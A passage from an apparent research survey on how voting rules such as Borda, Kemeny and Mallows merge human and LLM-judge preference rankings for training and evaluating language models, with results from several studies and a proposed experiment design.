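An earlier project, Devine's *Are You Sure?* (2024), used repeated rankings to decide which prompts to train on. GPT-4 ranked seven answers to each of 2,714 prompts in 62 languages, five times per prompt. Its rankings varied so much that the answer chosen as best came first all five times on only 8.4% of prompts.

Devine used Borda's rule to find the best and worst answers over the five rankings and trained an 8-billion-parameter model to favour the best over the worst. To measure how consistent the rankings were, he used Kendall's W. For m rankings of n answers without ties, it is

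$$W = \frac{12\sum_{i=1}^{n}(R_i - \bar{R})^2}{m^2(n^3-n)},$$

where R_i is the sum of the places that answer i received and R̄ is the average of those sums. W is 1 if all the rankings are identical and 0 if every answer has the same total. Borda's rule orders answers by the same totals, so W in effect measures how far apart the Borda scores are.

| Training data | Average score on MT-Bench, out of 10 |
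|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 7.42 |
| All prompts | 7.71 |
| Most consistent 75% | 7.78 |
| Most consistent 50% | 7.91 |
| Most consistent 25% | 7.84 |

Training on the more consistent half of the data gave a better model than training on all of it. A randomly chosen half did worse than the consistent half in all six languages tested, so the benefit didn't come just from using less data. But Russian accounts for about half of the gain, and the Russian test left out mathematics, coding and reasoning.

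Filtering by consistency makes the choice of voting rule less important, because most rules give the same result when the rankings agree. It also retains any consistent bias in the judge. GPT-4 Turbo, which is closely related to that judge, graded the final models, so the filter may have partly trained them to produce answers that GPT-4 Turbo rates highly.

### Six rules that gave the same order

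Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, trained on human preferences and used voting rules only to score the results. Sortition means choosing people by lottery, as for a citizens' assembly. They trained Llama models on four versions of the PRISM data:

- all 1,394 raters;
- all raters, weighted by their chance of selection for a panel that matched the US population;
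- one such panel of 145 raters;
- PRISM's own US sample of 230 raters.

These four models and the untrained one then answered 3,000 questions about principles that a representative group of Americans had written and voted on. GPT-5.2 ranked each set of answers five times, producing 15,000 rankings. Sana and colleagues merged the rankings in six ways, using Kemeny's rule, Borda's rule, Copeland's rule, and the Bradley–Terry, Plackett–Luce and Mallows models. All six methods put the model trained on the 145-rater panel's data first, followed by those trained on the US sample, the weighted data and the full data, and then the untrained model. The order was the same at all three model sizes, from 1 to 8 billion parameters.

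Such agreement is expected when thousands of rankings point the same way, and it is little evidence of what happens with three raters per prompt. The five repeats of each question also add less information than five independent rankings would. Two rankings of the same answers conflicted on about 11% of pairs, whereas the fitted Mallows model implies that two of the 15,000 rankings drawn at random would conflict on about 48%. By the effective-number formula, the 15,000 rankings carry as much information as roughly 3,700 independent ones.

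The gap between 11% and 48% also shows what the Mallows model treats as error. The paper reports a dispersion parameter of 0.219 for the largest model. This appears to be −log φ, which would make φ about 0.80 and the chance of ordering two adjacent items correctly 55%. But the judge was fairly consistent, and most of the variation arose because different models gave the best answer to different questions.

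Hu and colleagues merged rankings across questions to order a set of models, and the result depended on the aggregation rule. With their cycle-free graphs, the order from Kemeny's rule had a correlation of 71 with the reference ranking, where 100 is perfect, while the order from a method based on pairwise majorities had a correlation of 77.

In the sortition study, the choice of raters had a larger effect than the choice of scoring rule, but representativeness may not be the reason. At the largest size, the panel model's answers beat the full-data model's 62% of the time, and the weighted model's only 52%. The weighted method optimises exactly the average of what all possible panels would optimise, so the single panel may have been a lucky draw. Training also made about 20 passes over the panel's data, but only two over the full data. A shorter run for the panel and the US sample left the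 order unchanged but still made many more passes over their data.

### The missing comparison

No published training run appears to compare Kemeny-merged human rankings with raw pairs, majority labels or skill-weighted labels from the same raters. In the closest experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on either majority labels or every rater's vote. Kemeny's rule is the same as majority vote when each prompt has two answers, so their experiment covers the simplest case. Neither kind of model could distinguish pairs the raters disagreed on from pairs they agreed on.

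Settling the question would require several raters to rank the same answers to the same prompts. Researchers would then train otherwise identical reward models on different versions of the data.

| Training target | Comparison it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Every rater's pairs | Baseline that keeps the size of each majority |
| One majority label per pair | Effect of discarding the size of the majority |
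| Pairs from the Kemeny ranking | Effect of resolving cycles |
| Pairs from the weighted Kemeny ranking | Effect of estimating raters' skill |
| One rater per prompt, on more prompts at the same cost | Whether repeat ratings are worth paying for |

The second and third targets would rarely differ, because three raters ranking three answers seldom produce a cycle. A study of Kemeny's rule therefore needs more answers per prompt, or extra prompts where majorities conflict. The first target differs from the Kemeny pairs much more often, because three raters with p = 0.84 split on about 40% of neighbouring pairs.

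Researchers should score the models on the choices of raters left out of training. This would show which training target best predicts other raters' choices, but not which is most accurate, since the new raters may have the same biases. Items with known answers would test accuracy, especially if some pair a short correct answer with a long wrong one. If Kemeny aggregation improved predictions of new raters' choices but made the model worse on those items, it would have strengthened a shared bias.

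The test should also measure whether a predicted 70% chance of preference is right 70% of the time. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) examined this for classification. Models trained on the full distribution of annotators' labels had a calibration error of 0.019, compared with 0.082 for models trained on majority labels. Merged rankings also discard the size of the majority, so reward models trained on them may be poorly calibrated too. Rescaling each reward model's scores on separate validation data would show how much of the error this simple fix can remove.

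Detecting a one-point difference in accuracy between two reward models that disagree on 10% of test pairs takes about 7,800 pairs, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. Each target would also need several training runs to separate its effect from chance variation. If the reward models differ, the next step is to train language models with them and have people compare the answers.

Researchers could start with the Habermas Machine data, in which five people ranked the same four statements. They could merge four people's rankings, train a preference model on the result and use it to predict the fifth person's choices. Those statements have no correct order, so testing accuracy would require new rankings of answers that someone can check.
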